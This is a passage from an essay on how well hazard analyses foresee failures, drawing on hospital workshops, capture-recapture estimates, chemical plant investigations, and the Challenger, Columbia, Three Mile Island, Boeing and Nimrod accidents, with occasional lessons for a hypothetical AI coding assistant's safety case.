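The what-if group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Only 17 of the 61 had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial one. The FMEA group gave 12 hazards the highest risk rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the what-if list, and seven had no match at all. The longer session and the different people may explain some of the disagreement, although a structured method is supposed to make the result depend less on who takes part.

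Both groups also left out problems the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it barely appeared on either list. The task diagram covered only work under the service's direct control, so both groups paid less attention to the boundary with other services, where the most serious risks seemed to be. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment but set it aside because it didn't fit the format. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples.

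Even so, nine of the ten participants said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. People in the fault-tree experiment were similarly slow to notice that whole branches were missing. A developer could make the same mistake with the coding assistant by writing a threat list that covers the model but leaves out the tools customers connect to it.

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Suppose a biologist catches 20 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A later catch of 30 fish includes 15 with tags. Half of the second catch is tagged, so the 20 tagged fish are probably about half of all the fish, and the lake contains about 40. For hazards, the first team's list does the tagging and the second team's list is the later catch:

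Estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) ÷ hazards on both lists

Caseley and colleagues applied this to two companies competing for a British defence contract. Halfway through the assessment, the companies had lists of 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 46 × 40 ÷ 22, or about 84 hazards. The companies had found 64 between them, so about 20 seemed to be missing from both lists. At the end, they had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, for an estimate of about 47. They had listed 46 between them, so only about one seemed to be missing.

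Some of this improvement is an artefact. The first lists included hazards from optional extras that the customer later dropped, and without them the first estimate falls to about 68. In addition, a different safety auditor matched the second pair of lists without seeing the first auditor's results, and matching takes judgement. For example, one company listed "human error" where the other had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals.

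The estimate depends heavily on how we count partial matches. Potts and colleagues counted each one as half a match and estimated that the warfarin service had about 190 risks, of which the two workshops had found roughly 110. The same lists imply about 270 risks if we count only full matches, and about 150 if we count every partial match as a full one.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the teams search independently and every hazard is equally likely to be found. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 40 of which neither team would ever think of. Each team finds 48 of the other 60, and by chance about 38 of these appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 60, which is the number of hazards the teams were able to find, and the other 40 have no effect on the estimate.

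Hazards that are merely difficult to find usually bias the estimate in the same direction. In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team lists 30 hazards and another lists 20, all of which are also on the first team's list. The formula implies that the first team found every hazard, but the second team may have worked quickly and found only the obvious ones.

The hospital studies contain examples of shared blind spots. Both antibiotic teams, for instance, failed to list omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Potts and colleagues note that the two teams had few risks in common, so capture-recapture would have indicated that many were missing, but nothing in the lists could have shown that omitted doses were among them. The two defence companies may also have missed the same hazards, because they worked to the same requirements and safety standard, with similar methods and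 similarly qualified staff. Their final estimate of 47 hazards is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Teams that search in very different ways can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, because their lists overlap less than chance would predict. This may have happened to some extent in the warfarin workshops. A safety team can learn more from a small overlap than from a large one. If two competent groups produce very different lists, at least one list is badly incomplete. Nearly identical lists are harder to interpret, because the groups may have found almost everything or may just think alike.

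The defence companies agreed less about how severe the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, and in two cases one company rated the hazard negligible while the other rated it catastrophic. Some of these differences were reasonable, since the companies had different designs and one used more toxic materials. The differences would still have led the companies to put their effort into different hazards.

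### Analyses that came before the accident

Accident investigations can supply an analysis that was finished before the failure, which most of these studies lack. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious accidents at chemical plants. Kaszniak (2010), in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, used its findings to show how hazards had remained "undetected or unappreciated" in the plants' own analyses. The 21 accidents that Kaszniak reviewed happened between 1998 and 2008, killed 39 people and injured 282, according to MacGregor's summary in *Results Matter*. The most common shortcoming in the analyses was a failure to identify credible causes of an accident.

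Incident records don't give us a hit rate for hazard analyses, because plants that fixed a listed hazard in time are missing from the sample. Some plants that had accidents also weren't required to do a hazard analysis. Of the 68 completed Chemical Safety Board investigations that Baybutt (2016) studied, only 28 concerned processes covered by the federal process safety rule, which requires one.

Hazard analysis was also less prominent in a later review, *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021), which examined 79 incidents from the following decade. The three most common contributing factors were design, preventive maintenance, and safeguards and controls. Hazard analysis had its own category but was not among them. The two reviews' findings may differ less than they seem to, because an investigator can record the same bad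 pipe layout as a design flaw or as a hazard that the analysis should have caught. Kaszniak was also looking specifically for problems with the analyses. Neither review is enough to conclude that poor hazard identification is the main cause of chemical accidents.

MacGregor's own solution is to follow the flow of material through a plant and work out what happens as each component fails. At three oil and gas facilities, this method identified 1,682 possible causes of trouble, compared with 822 from the HAZOPs, though at the largest facility it missed 95 causes that the HAZOP had listed. But MacGregor promotes the method, the comparison only counts causes, and no accident record shows which of the extra ones mattered.

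Long lists can also contain many wrong or useless entries. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers describe an early automated system for generating HAZOP scenarios. Reviewers judged only 10% to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful. This is a different kind of precision from the 32% in the radiotherapy study, because a scenario could be useful without ever having happened. Other developers of automated systems reported much better results.

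The closest thing to a controlled forward-looking test comes from a fertiliser plant. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that an expert team carried out a HAZOP before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had missed the need to close a gas supply valve when one of the reactors shut down, and this omission contributed to the fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire and had only the information available before the plant opened, then analysed the same system with STPA, a newer method that looks for commands from people or computers that would be unsafe in particular circumstances, even if no component breaks. The second team found the problem with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

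Keeping the second team ignorant of the fire was a good precaution that most studies of hazard analysis lack. But the researchers chose an incident that the HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA. A fair comparison would include failures that HAZOP caught and count how many scenarios each method listed to find them. Leveson, who reports the test as evidence for STPA, also created STPA. The result is still plausible, because analysts using HAZOP examine what happens when a process departs from its intended operation, and here the intended operation was itself incomplete.

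Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessments. In the coding assistant's safety case, the claim most likely to fail would then be that the list of threats is complete. Any unforeseen threat would confirm that prediction, so it is useful only with some account of how hazards get left out.

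*On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) describes several ways a hazard analysis can miss accidents. Some hazards fall outside the scope of the study. Others come up in discussion, but the team rejects them as not credible, often because nobody present has seen them happen. Analysts study a plant one section at a time, which makes it hard to spot an accident whose causes lie in different sections. Long chains of events are also hard to imagine, and teams tend to dismiss them as too unlikely. After finding one serious hazard, a team may feel it has done its job and move on too soon.

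At least one of these habits has lasted. In *PHAs*, a guide to common oversights in hazard analysis, Miller and Lakhani (2025) report that teams often dismiss severe accidents because they would require several independent failures to coincide. Miller and Lakhani point out that past catastrophes rarely had a single cause. They advise teams to assume the bad outcome has happened and work out how to detect and limit it, even if nobody can think of a cause.

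Based on these explanations, a reviewer of a safety case can ask which threats the team ruled out of scope, which it rejected as not credible, and which would need two safeguards to fail together. These questions are more useful than asking whether anything is missing, because the team will have thought of some of the missing hazards and then removed them.

A hazard that stays on the list may still cause an accident. Baybutt notes that the team may judge it too minor for a recommendation, that managers may decide to accept the risk, or that the accident may happen before the scheduled repair is done. Miller and Lakhani add that the safeguards a team relied on may fail, or may never have been real safeguards. The hit rates from the hospitals and the Finnish plants don't reflect any of this, because a hazard counts as identified even if the analysts wrote that the existing protection was good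 enough.

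## Accidents in which the failed part had been analysed beforehand

In several of the best-documented accidents of the past half-century, analysts had studied the part that failed, or one next to it, well before the loss. Official investigators later published much of their analysis, so we can assess each accident by the four grades of prediction: whether the part was listed as a possible failure, whether the team ranked it near the top, whether anyone identified the right mechanism, and whether anyone acted.

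### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with a pair of rubber O-rings to seal each joint between them.

NASA already had a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of the shuttle's hardware. NASA classed an item as Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, or as 1R if a backup would also have to fail. These items broke NASA's design rules, so each needed a waiver supported by a written argument for flying with it, which was in effect a small safety case.

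According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster joint went onto the critical items list in November 1980 as a 1R item. In December 1982 NASA moved it up to Criticality 1, because tests had shown that the second O-ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew". NASA approved a waiver for the joint in March 1983, a week before the next flight. The entry clearly qualifies for the lowest grade, since it was written more than three years before the accident.

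Being on the list did little to single out a part, because the list was so long. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) gives a total of 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items before the accident. Spending an hour on each would have taken a manager more than a year of full-time work. NASA did not formally rank the items within a category, and its managers tended to argue that all were equally catastrophic and so deserved equal treatment.

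The council's committee called it illogical to ignore probability, since some of the items were extremely unlikely to fail or to cause the worst case if they did. Before Challenger, the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle, had 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight, none of which produced the worst case. Managers who had seen that record had some reason to stop fearing the category. The committee pointed to nuclear plants, where a probabilistic risk assessment typically starts with several million accident sequences, of which five to ten turn out to carry 90% of the risk. After the accident, NASA redid its analysis under stricter rules, and the number of items rose to 4,686.

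The written argument for keeping the joint was also one-sided. It cited successful firings and 1,076 successfully tested joints on the Titan III, an older rocket. It left out how the Titan's joints differed, a failure in a burst test, and the erosion that engineers had found on an O-ring after the second shuttle flight. Nobody updated it as later flights came back with more damage. Because it contained hardly any defeaters, anyone who read it in 1985 would have been more confident than the facts justified.

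Some engineers understood the mechanism much better than the list indicated. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In a memo that Ray wrote and a superior signed in January 1978, they called for a remedy to prevent "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", a nearly correct prediction of the accident eight years later.

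When NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, analysed the second O-ring in 1982 and 1983, they considered the geometry of the joint but ignored temperature, although cold makes rubber slower to spring back into a widening gap. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, NASA's own review team adds that nobody had tested the joints under the full range of conditions in the contract.

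The Commission's list of joint temperatures and O-ring damage for each flight shows that damage had been more common on colder flights before the Challenger accident. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Four of those flights had launched with the joints below 65°F, and all four had signs of heat or erosion in a joint of the type that later failed, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights. Challenger's joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight.

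The link between cold and joint damage was harder to see at the time because there was a good rival explanation. From the tenth flight onwards, NASA tested the joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the protective putty. Six of the seven damaged flights came after that change. An analyst would have had to look at the 15 high-pressure flights separately to find that all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. Reassuringly, three ground firings between 40 and 49°F had also shown no damage, but technicians had not prepared the putty on the qualification motors as they did for flight. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had done no trend analysis on the O-rings.

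The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers argued that it was too cold to fly, and managers overruled them. By then NASA had been accepting O-ring damage for years. In April 1985 a primary O-ring in the booster's nozzle joint, a different joint from the one that failed on Challenger, eroded to a depth of 0.171 inches, when engineers had expected at most 0.070 inches. So large an error should have discredited the theory behind the forecast, but the shuttle kept flying with the same joints.

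While the fleet was grounded, groups within NASA listed the items they thought needed attention, and managers chose 90 of them to redesign, test or analyse before the next flight. The number of mandatory changes later grew to 159. According to the National Research Council, most addressed longstanding concerns that engineers had raised before the accident. Only one of 23 changes to the main engine and four of 48 changes to the orbiter originated in the FMEA or the hazard analysis.

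All of the first 90 came from the two highest categories, so the grounding had cut a list of 2,369 items by about 96%. We don't know how many of the 90 would ever have failed, but the list was short enough for a manager to read. A developer could ask its staff, without waiting for a disaster, what they would fix if the launch were delayed by a year.

### Columbia

After the Challenger accident, NASA asked Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study some part of the shuttle. Ruvinsky (2003), in *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*, reports that she passed over the O-rings because she expected NASA to work on those exhaustively anyway, and wanted to "try to get the next one". She and her student Paul Fischbeck chose the heat shield, which had more than 20,000 tiles, and delivered their report in December 1990.

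They describe the method in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994). They divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each zone:

1. A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because it was badly glued.
2. The tiles next to it come off too.
3. Heat burns through the skin under a gap of that size.
4. The burn-through disables a critical system underneath.

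Multiplying the four probabilities gives roughly what a zone contributes to the risk of losing the shuttle. Suppose a zone has a 5% chance of losing a tile on a given flight, a 10% chance that the gap then spreads, and a 20% chance that heat burns through the larger gap. If a critical system lies underneath and has a 50% chance of failing after a burn-through, the chance of losing a shuttle because of that zone is one in 2,000 per flight. If little of importance lies under the skin and the last probability is only 2%, the chance is one in 50,000, even though the tiles are just as likely to come off. This is how some of the most critical tiles could lie outside the hottest areas.

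Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk. On average, a tile in that group was therefore about 32 times as dangerous as one outside it. NASA's critical items list did not include such a comparison. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the external fuel tank and the boosters, because it could come off at launch and hit those tiles. They calculated that such improvements could reduce the chance of an accident caused by the tiles by about 70%.

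NASA took some of the advice. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), the Kennedy Space Center ran special tests on the critical zones, and Paté-Cornell heard that the Marshall centre had reinforced the attachment of the foam insulation on the tank. She also heard that the Johnson Space Center had decided the report was no reason to change how it maintained the tiles. Fischbeck also credited NASA with changing the foam and setting stricter limits on ice, but said the problems were "never completely resolved".

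On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam from the external tank had hit the left wing during launch. Within two weeks, Carnegie Mellon Today's *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result* presented Fischbeck's 1990 report as a warning of this kind of accident, and many other news outlets took an interest in it.

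The warning was about foam, and foam did cause the breach, but in a reinforced carbon panel rather than a tile. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, investigators traced it to the eighth panel on the leading edge of the left wing. NASA's original specifications had required essentially no impact resistance from these panels. They turned out to be much tougher than that, but when investigators fired foam at them, the damage ranged from cracks to a hole 16 by 17 inches across. The 1990 model covered only tiles, so however carefully it was built, it could not have ranked a carbon panel first. This fits well with Baybutt's first explanation of how hazard analyses miss accidents, which is that the hazard lies outside the scope of the study.

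Before the cause was known, Paté-Cornell told Ruvinsky that the study was a risk analysis and not a prediction, and added, "It's the kind of jackpot you hope you never hit." I think she was right not to call it a prediction, because the study identified the right source of damage and the right kind of event but the wrong part as the one that would be damaged.

The error mattered less for the recommendation to keep foam from coming off the tank than for the one to inspect the tiles' bonds better. Better inspection would not have saved Columbia, but keeping the foam on the tank would have, regardless of which part of the wing was in its path. A team that isn't sure which part will break may do better to remove a cause that threatens several parts.

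NASA had plenty of later evidence that its changes to the foam were not enough. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. The piece that hit Columbia came from a ramp-shaped section of the insulation, and the left-hand ramp had shed foam on seven of 72 missions. After it did so in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, NASA made no changes to the tank and let the deadline for finding the cause slip until after Columbia's launch. Managers had come to class falling foam as an "accepted risk". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares this with NASA's earlier treatment of the O-rings, and concludes that by the eve of the accident NASA had again become unconcerned about unexpected behaviour.

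During Columbia's last flight, engineers knew that the foam might have hit the carbon panels. Their briefings to the mission's managers covered the tiles but not the panels, and none of the managers asked about the panels. The engineers and managers thus missed a second chance to correct the analysts' mistake about which part the foam would damage.

### Three Mile Island

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was more ambitious than the tile study. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen tried to estimate the risk of an entire nuclear plant, in the first large probabilistic risk assessment of one. Until then, regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk, mainly because they were much more common.

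Four years later, on 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania because of a small leak and human error. A relief valve had opened correctly to release pressure but then stuck open. The indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, which misled the operators. Cooling water was escaping, but the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, was rising. The operators concluded that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered.

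The study ranked the right type of accident above the one that regulators were worried about, and none of the other analyses in this section did as well on the second grade. The study was much weaker on the mechanism. Rasmussen's team modelled operators mostly as people who might forget a step or do it wrongly, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island switched off a working safeguard because their training had taught them to fear an overfilled pressuriser. The team also based its calculations on two plants from other manufacturers, so the study did not cover how the Three Mile Island design behaved with a stuck valve.

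A near miss in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gave a much closer warning of the Three Mile Island accident. The same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. The core survived because the reactor was running at low power and the operators noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, realised what would have happened at full power. Early in 1978 he urged the company to give operators new instructions, but it had still not sent them out when the accident happened. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately pointed out that the water level could mislead operators during a small leak.

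Dunn had identified the roles of the valve, the pumps and the operators' mistake more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. He didn't need a model of the whole plant, because nearly all the same failures had already occurred in an incident at Davis-Besse. The industry could have learned which class of accident to take seriously from the *Reactor Safety Study*, and what to change from Davis-Besse. The study's ranking would have made the importance of Dunn's memo easier to see, but few people seem to have connected the two.

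### The Boeing 787 and 737 MAX

Boeing's analysts covered the failing part of both aircraft, and in both cases a wrong assumption made the failure look minor.

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within ten days. One burned on an aircraft parked in Boston, and the other forced a flight in Japan to make an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the fleet. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Boston fire, found that Boeing had considered a short circuit inside a battery cell but assumed that the cell would release smoke without starting a fire or setting off the cells around it. Boeing based this assumption on a test in which the battery's manufacturer drove a nail into a cell and saw smoke but no flames. In Boston the failure spread from cell to cell. The aircraft was well protected against overcharging, which Boeing did regard as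 a fire hazard and had put much of its effort into preventing.

The 737 MAX had new flight software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's analysts considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and rated this failure "major", two levels below "catastrophic". They assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

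To check this, Boeing had test pilots deal with the unwanted movement in a simulator. According to the NTSB, it did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause the movement in real life. On the two flights that crashed, a failed sensor also made the control column vibrate and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to diagnose the unwanted movement while dealing with several other problems. MCAS also kept reactivating after the crews corrected the movement. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

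The "major" rating let Boeing justify relying on a single sensor and gave it less reason to examine the combinations of failures that might lead to a crash. A more cautious design might have saved the aircraft even though the analysts were wrong about the pilots. But severity scores usually include a guess about how well people will respond, so an error in that guess can also lower the failure's ranking. The developer of the coding assistant could make the same mistake if it rated a gap in its filters as minor because it expected staff to spot the misuse within an hour, but had only ever timed staff who knew that a drill was under way.

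Congressional investigators later found that some people at Boeing had come closer to predicting the failure. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, which it was.

After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots of the existing procedure and began work on new software. The reminder was a reasonable stopgap if pilots could be relied on to recognise the problem, but the crash had put that assumption in doubt. The new software was not ready when the second aircraft crashed, less than five months after the first.

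### Nimrod

The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had an actual safety case, whereas the documents in the other accidents only resembled one. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The military's Board of Inquiry thought that fuel had most probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and touched an exposed part of a hot-air duct (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

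BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, drew up its safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team between 2001 and 2005, finishing about a year before the fire. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

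Haddon-Cave also wrote that the Nimrod safety case "missed the key dangers", although it did list the fatal hazard. Extracts from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* show that BAE Systems had listed it as H73 but left the entry "Open" and "Unclassified", which meant that nobody had finished assessing it. In all, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% had no classification.

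The project team then had to deal with what was left, and it graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable". Army Technology reports that the head of the team, George Baber, told the inquest that the grade should have been higher, which would have led to further action. Baber also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. Anyone checking the compartment for that flaw could have seen both the couplings and the pipe.

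The Nimrod's analysts therefore achieved the lowest grade of prediction but not the second. It is harder to explain why several organisations were content with a document with so many unfinished entries. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* attributes this to the aircraft's long record of success. People widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it, an exercise Haddon-Cave called "tickbox".

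A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. If the true rate were one fire in every 100,000 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record, so even a long clean history can't rule out a rate that most people would find alarming. The team should have counted leaks and duct failures instead, because they happen much more often than the fires they can cause. According to *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review, nobody had been monitoring trends in fuel leaks or had analysed the history of duct failures. The "Improbable" rating was therefore a guess about both, although the Ministry could have measured them.

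The Nimrod had no safety case for most of its life. Once it had one, managers could point to a finished document that included the hazard. Engineers complain about this as "paper safety", and it is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that requiring a safety case will make people look harder at hazards.

### How the predictions compare

The grades below are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. The table also shows where individual engineers did better than the formal analysis.

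| Accident | Failing part on the list | Ranked near the top | Right mechanism | Acted on in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Yes | Only in a top category of 2,369 items | Mostly, but the entry left out the cold, which some engineers raised the night before | No |
| Columbia, 2003 (tile study) | No, it covered the tiles beside the panel | No | Partly: falling foam, but the wrong target | Partly: NASA changed the foam, but it kept coming off |
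| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes, as a type of accident | Yes | Not in the study, but one engineer had it by 1978 | No |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes | No | Not in the analysis, though some staff had raised parts of it | No, the software fix came too late |
| Nimrod, 2006 | Yes | No, "improbable" | Broadly | No |

The columns shouldn't be read as success rates, because they reflect how the accidents were selected. The first is full of yeses because an accident was included only if the failed part or a neighbouring one had been analysed beforehand. That column doesn't measure how often analysts list the right part, and the hospital and process-plant studies are a better guide to that. Selection also shapes the last column, since a warning that somebody acts on in time doesn't lead to a famous accident.

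Selection also distorts the second column, although it looks more informative. Suppose analysts examine 100 flaws, each of which will cause an accident unless someone repairs it. They correctly rank 70 near the top and wrongly rank 30 near the bottom. Their managers then repair nine in ten of the flaws near the top and none of the others, so seven accidents come from the first group and 30 from the second. An investigator who studies only these 37 accidents will conclude that the analysts ranked 19% of the flaws correctly, when the true figure was 70%. A ranking appears less accurate in the accident record when managers repair more of the flaws it places near the top.

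Accidents with well-documented warnings are also more likely to become famous, which adds a bias in the other direction. An inquiry that finds an ignored memo makes a better story than one that finds nobody foresaw the failure, and engineers teach it for decades. Ray's and Dunn's memos are impressive, but we don't know how many equally worried memos their colleagues wrote about parts that never failed.

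## Predicted risk compared with actual losses

Probabilistic risk assessments test foresight more fairly than famous accidents do, because we can compare the probability of loss each one predicts with actual losses over many flights or years of operation. If losses are much more common than predicted, some of the danger probably comes from causes that the analysts left out or greatly underestimated. Engineers call this "unknown and underappreciated risk."

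Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared predicted risk with actual losses, mainly for spaceflight but with some data on reactors and military equipment. They concluded that for a complex system with little operating experience, the risk missing from the model is typically about four times the risk in it, which would make the true total about five times the calculated one.

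### The space shuttle in hindsight

Early estimates of NASA's risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 35 flights to one in 100,000. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, the director of shuttle operations said the agency's figure before the Challenger accident was one in 10,000. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that managers put the risk at one in 100,000 and working engineers at about one in 100. In 1982, a contractor relying on engineering judgement estimated between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A year later another contractor, Weatherwax, used more historical data and estimated about one in 35.

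Missing causes don't explain the most optimistic figures. Jones recounts that one study found solid rocket boosters failed in about one in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. To learn about the limits of foresight, we need to know how close a careful analyst could have come with all the available information.

Benjamin and colleagues began with *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), in which Hamlin, a NASA engineer, reran NASA's risk model from late in the programme for the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The model drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, reports that the estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle was one in 12 for the first flight and one in 90 near the end of the programme.

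Benjamin then estimated the risk the same model would have produced if neither accident had happened. In the hindsight model, two scenarios made up roughly 70% of the first flight's risk: debris striking the orbiter during ascent, and a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor. Benjamin replaced their probabilities with the much lower modern values, about one in 940 and one in 1,500, and the total risk fell from one in 12 to one in 42.

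The true risk of the first flight was therefore about 3.5 times what a good model would have shown. Benjamin and colleagues put the ratio at about five before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three before the 87th. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper report that gives the risk just before the Challenger accident, as estimated in hindsight, as one in 10. At a ratio of five, a detailed model would have shown about one in 50.

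In the same newspaper report, the shuttle programme's manager said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. This is partly fair, because none of the early estimates was as high as one in 10. But Weatherwax's estimate of one in 35 was slightly more pessimistic than the one in 42 that Benjamin calculated for an analyst without hindsight. NASA could have had a figure in 1983 that was within a factor of about three or four of the real risk.

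The ratio of five is much less certain than it looks. The modern values for debris and motor failure describe a shuttle with redesigned booster joints and less falling foam, so they only stand in for what an analyst would have believed in 1981. Benjamin also changed only those two entries, so everything else NASA learned in 30 years still counts as known from the start. For example, Orr's analysis led NASA to add flight software errors to the model, with a risk of one in 600 on the first flight. If analysts in 1981 would have missed other causes too, the true ratio was higher.

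The flight record suggests that the hindsight risk may instead be too high. At one in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights, more than the two it had in all 135. The chance of one loss or none in those 25 flights would still have been about 27%. But at one in 50, the chance of at least one loss is about 40%, so the early flights don't show which figure was right. The ratio depends mostly on how dangerous engineers judged the joints and the foam to have been once they knew that each had caused a fatal accident.

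A good match between a model and the record can also mislead. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of one in 85 and noted that it agreed well with two losses in 129 flights, or one in 65. But NASA had built the model after both accidents, so the match was not a successful prediction.

Benjamin and colleagues class the risks behind both shuttle accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown, because engineers already knew about both dangers. Most of the risk missing from NASA's estimates therefore came from causes it had rated too low, so listing more hazards would not have brought the estimates into line with actual losses.

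### Why failure rates fall with experience

Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough to provide a larger sample. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among the 15 that flew at least five times, 28% of the first five launches failed. About 7% of all launches across the 19 systems failed.

These two averages aren't quite comparable, because the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets account for 43% of all launches and dominate the long-run figure. If we count each of the 13 systems with at least 25 launches equally, about 25% of early launches failed, compared with 8% over the long run, which is about a threefold improvement rather than a fourfold one. The table also leaves out the Soviet N-1 Moon rocket, which failed on all four of its launches, so the true early failure rate for new rockets may be higher than 28%.

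For the four systems that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely (Soyuz and Molniya, Atlas, Delta and the shuttle), the chance of loss halved after about 40 flights. They attribute this to a policy of removing each unexpected cause of loss as soon as it appeared. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) describes an example. The Falcon 9 failed on its nineteenth flight, apparently because a strut certified to hold 10,000 pounds broke under about 2,000. SpaceX stopped using those struts, planned to test each new one individually, and added quality checks for other parts from outside suppliers, so its response to one failure could prevent several others.

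The shuttle's safety improved less evenly than the smooth curve suggests. Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps, mostly after major events such as the two accidents, and barely changed over the first 25 flights. NASA had often seen damaged O-rings by then, but seeing damage lowers the risk only if someone fixes the problem. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after the Challenger accident cut the total risk by about 40%.

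Changes can also make a system more dangerous. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, more debris hit the orbiter, and the calculated risk rose by about 80%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a later article, gives disabling the ejection seats as another example. A team that counts on risk halving every 40 flights therefore has to check that its changes reduce the risk.

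### The reactor record

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated that nuclear reactors would have one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had core-melt accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues calculate a rate of about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, an early rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the prediction.

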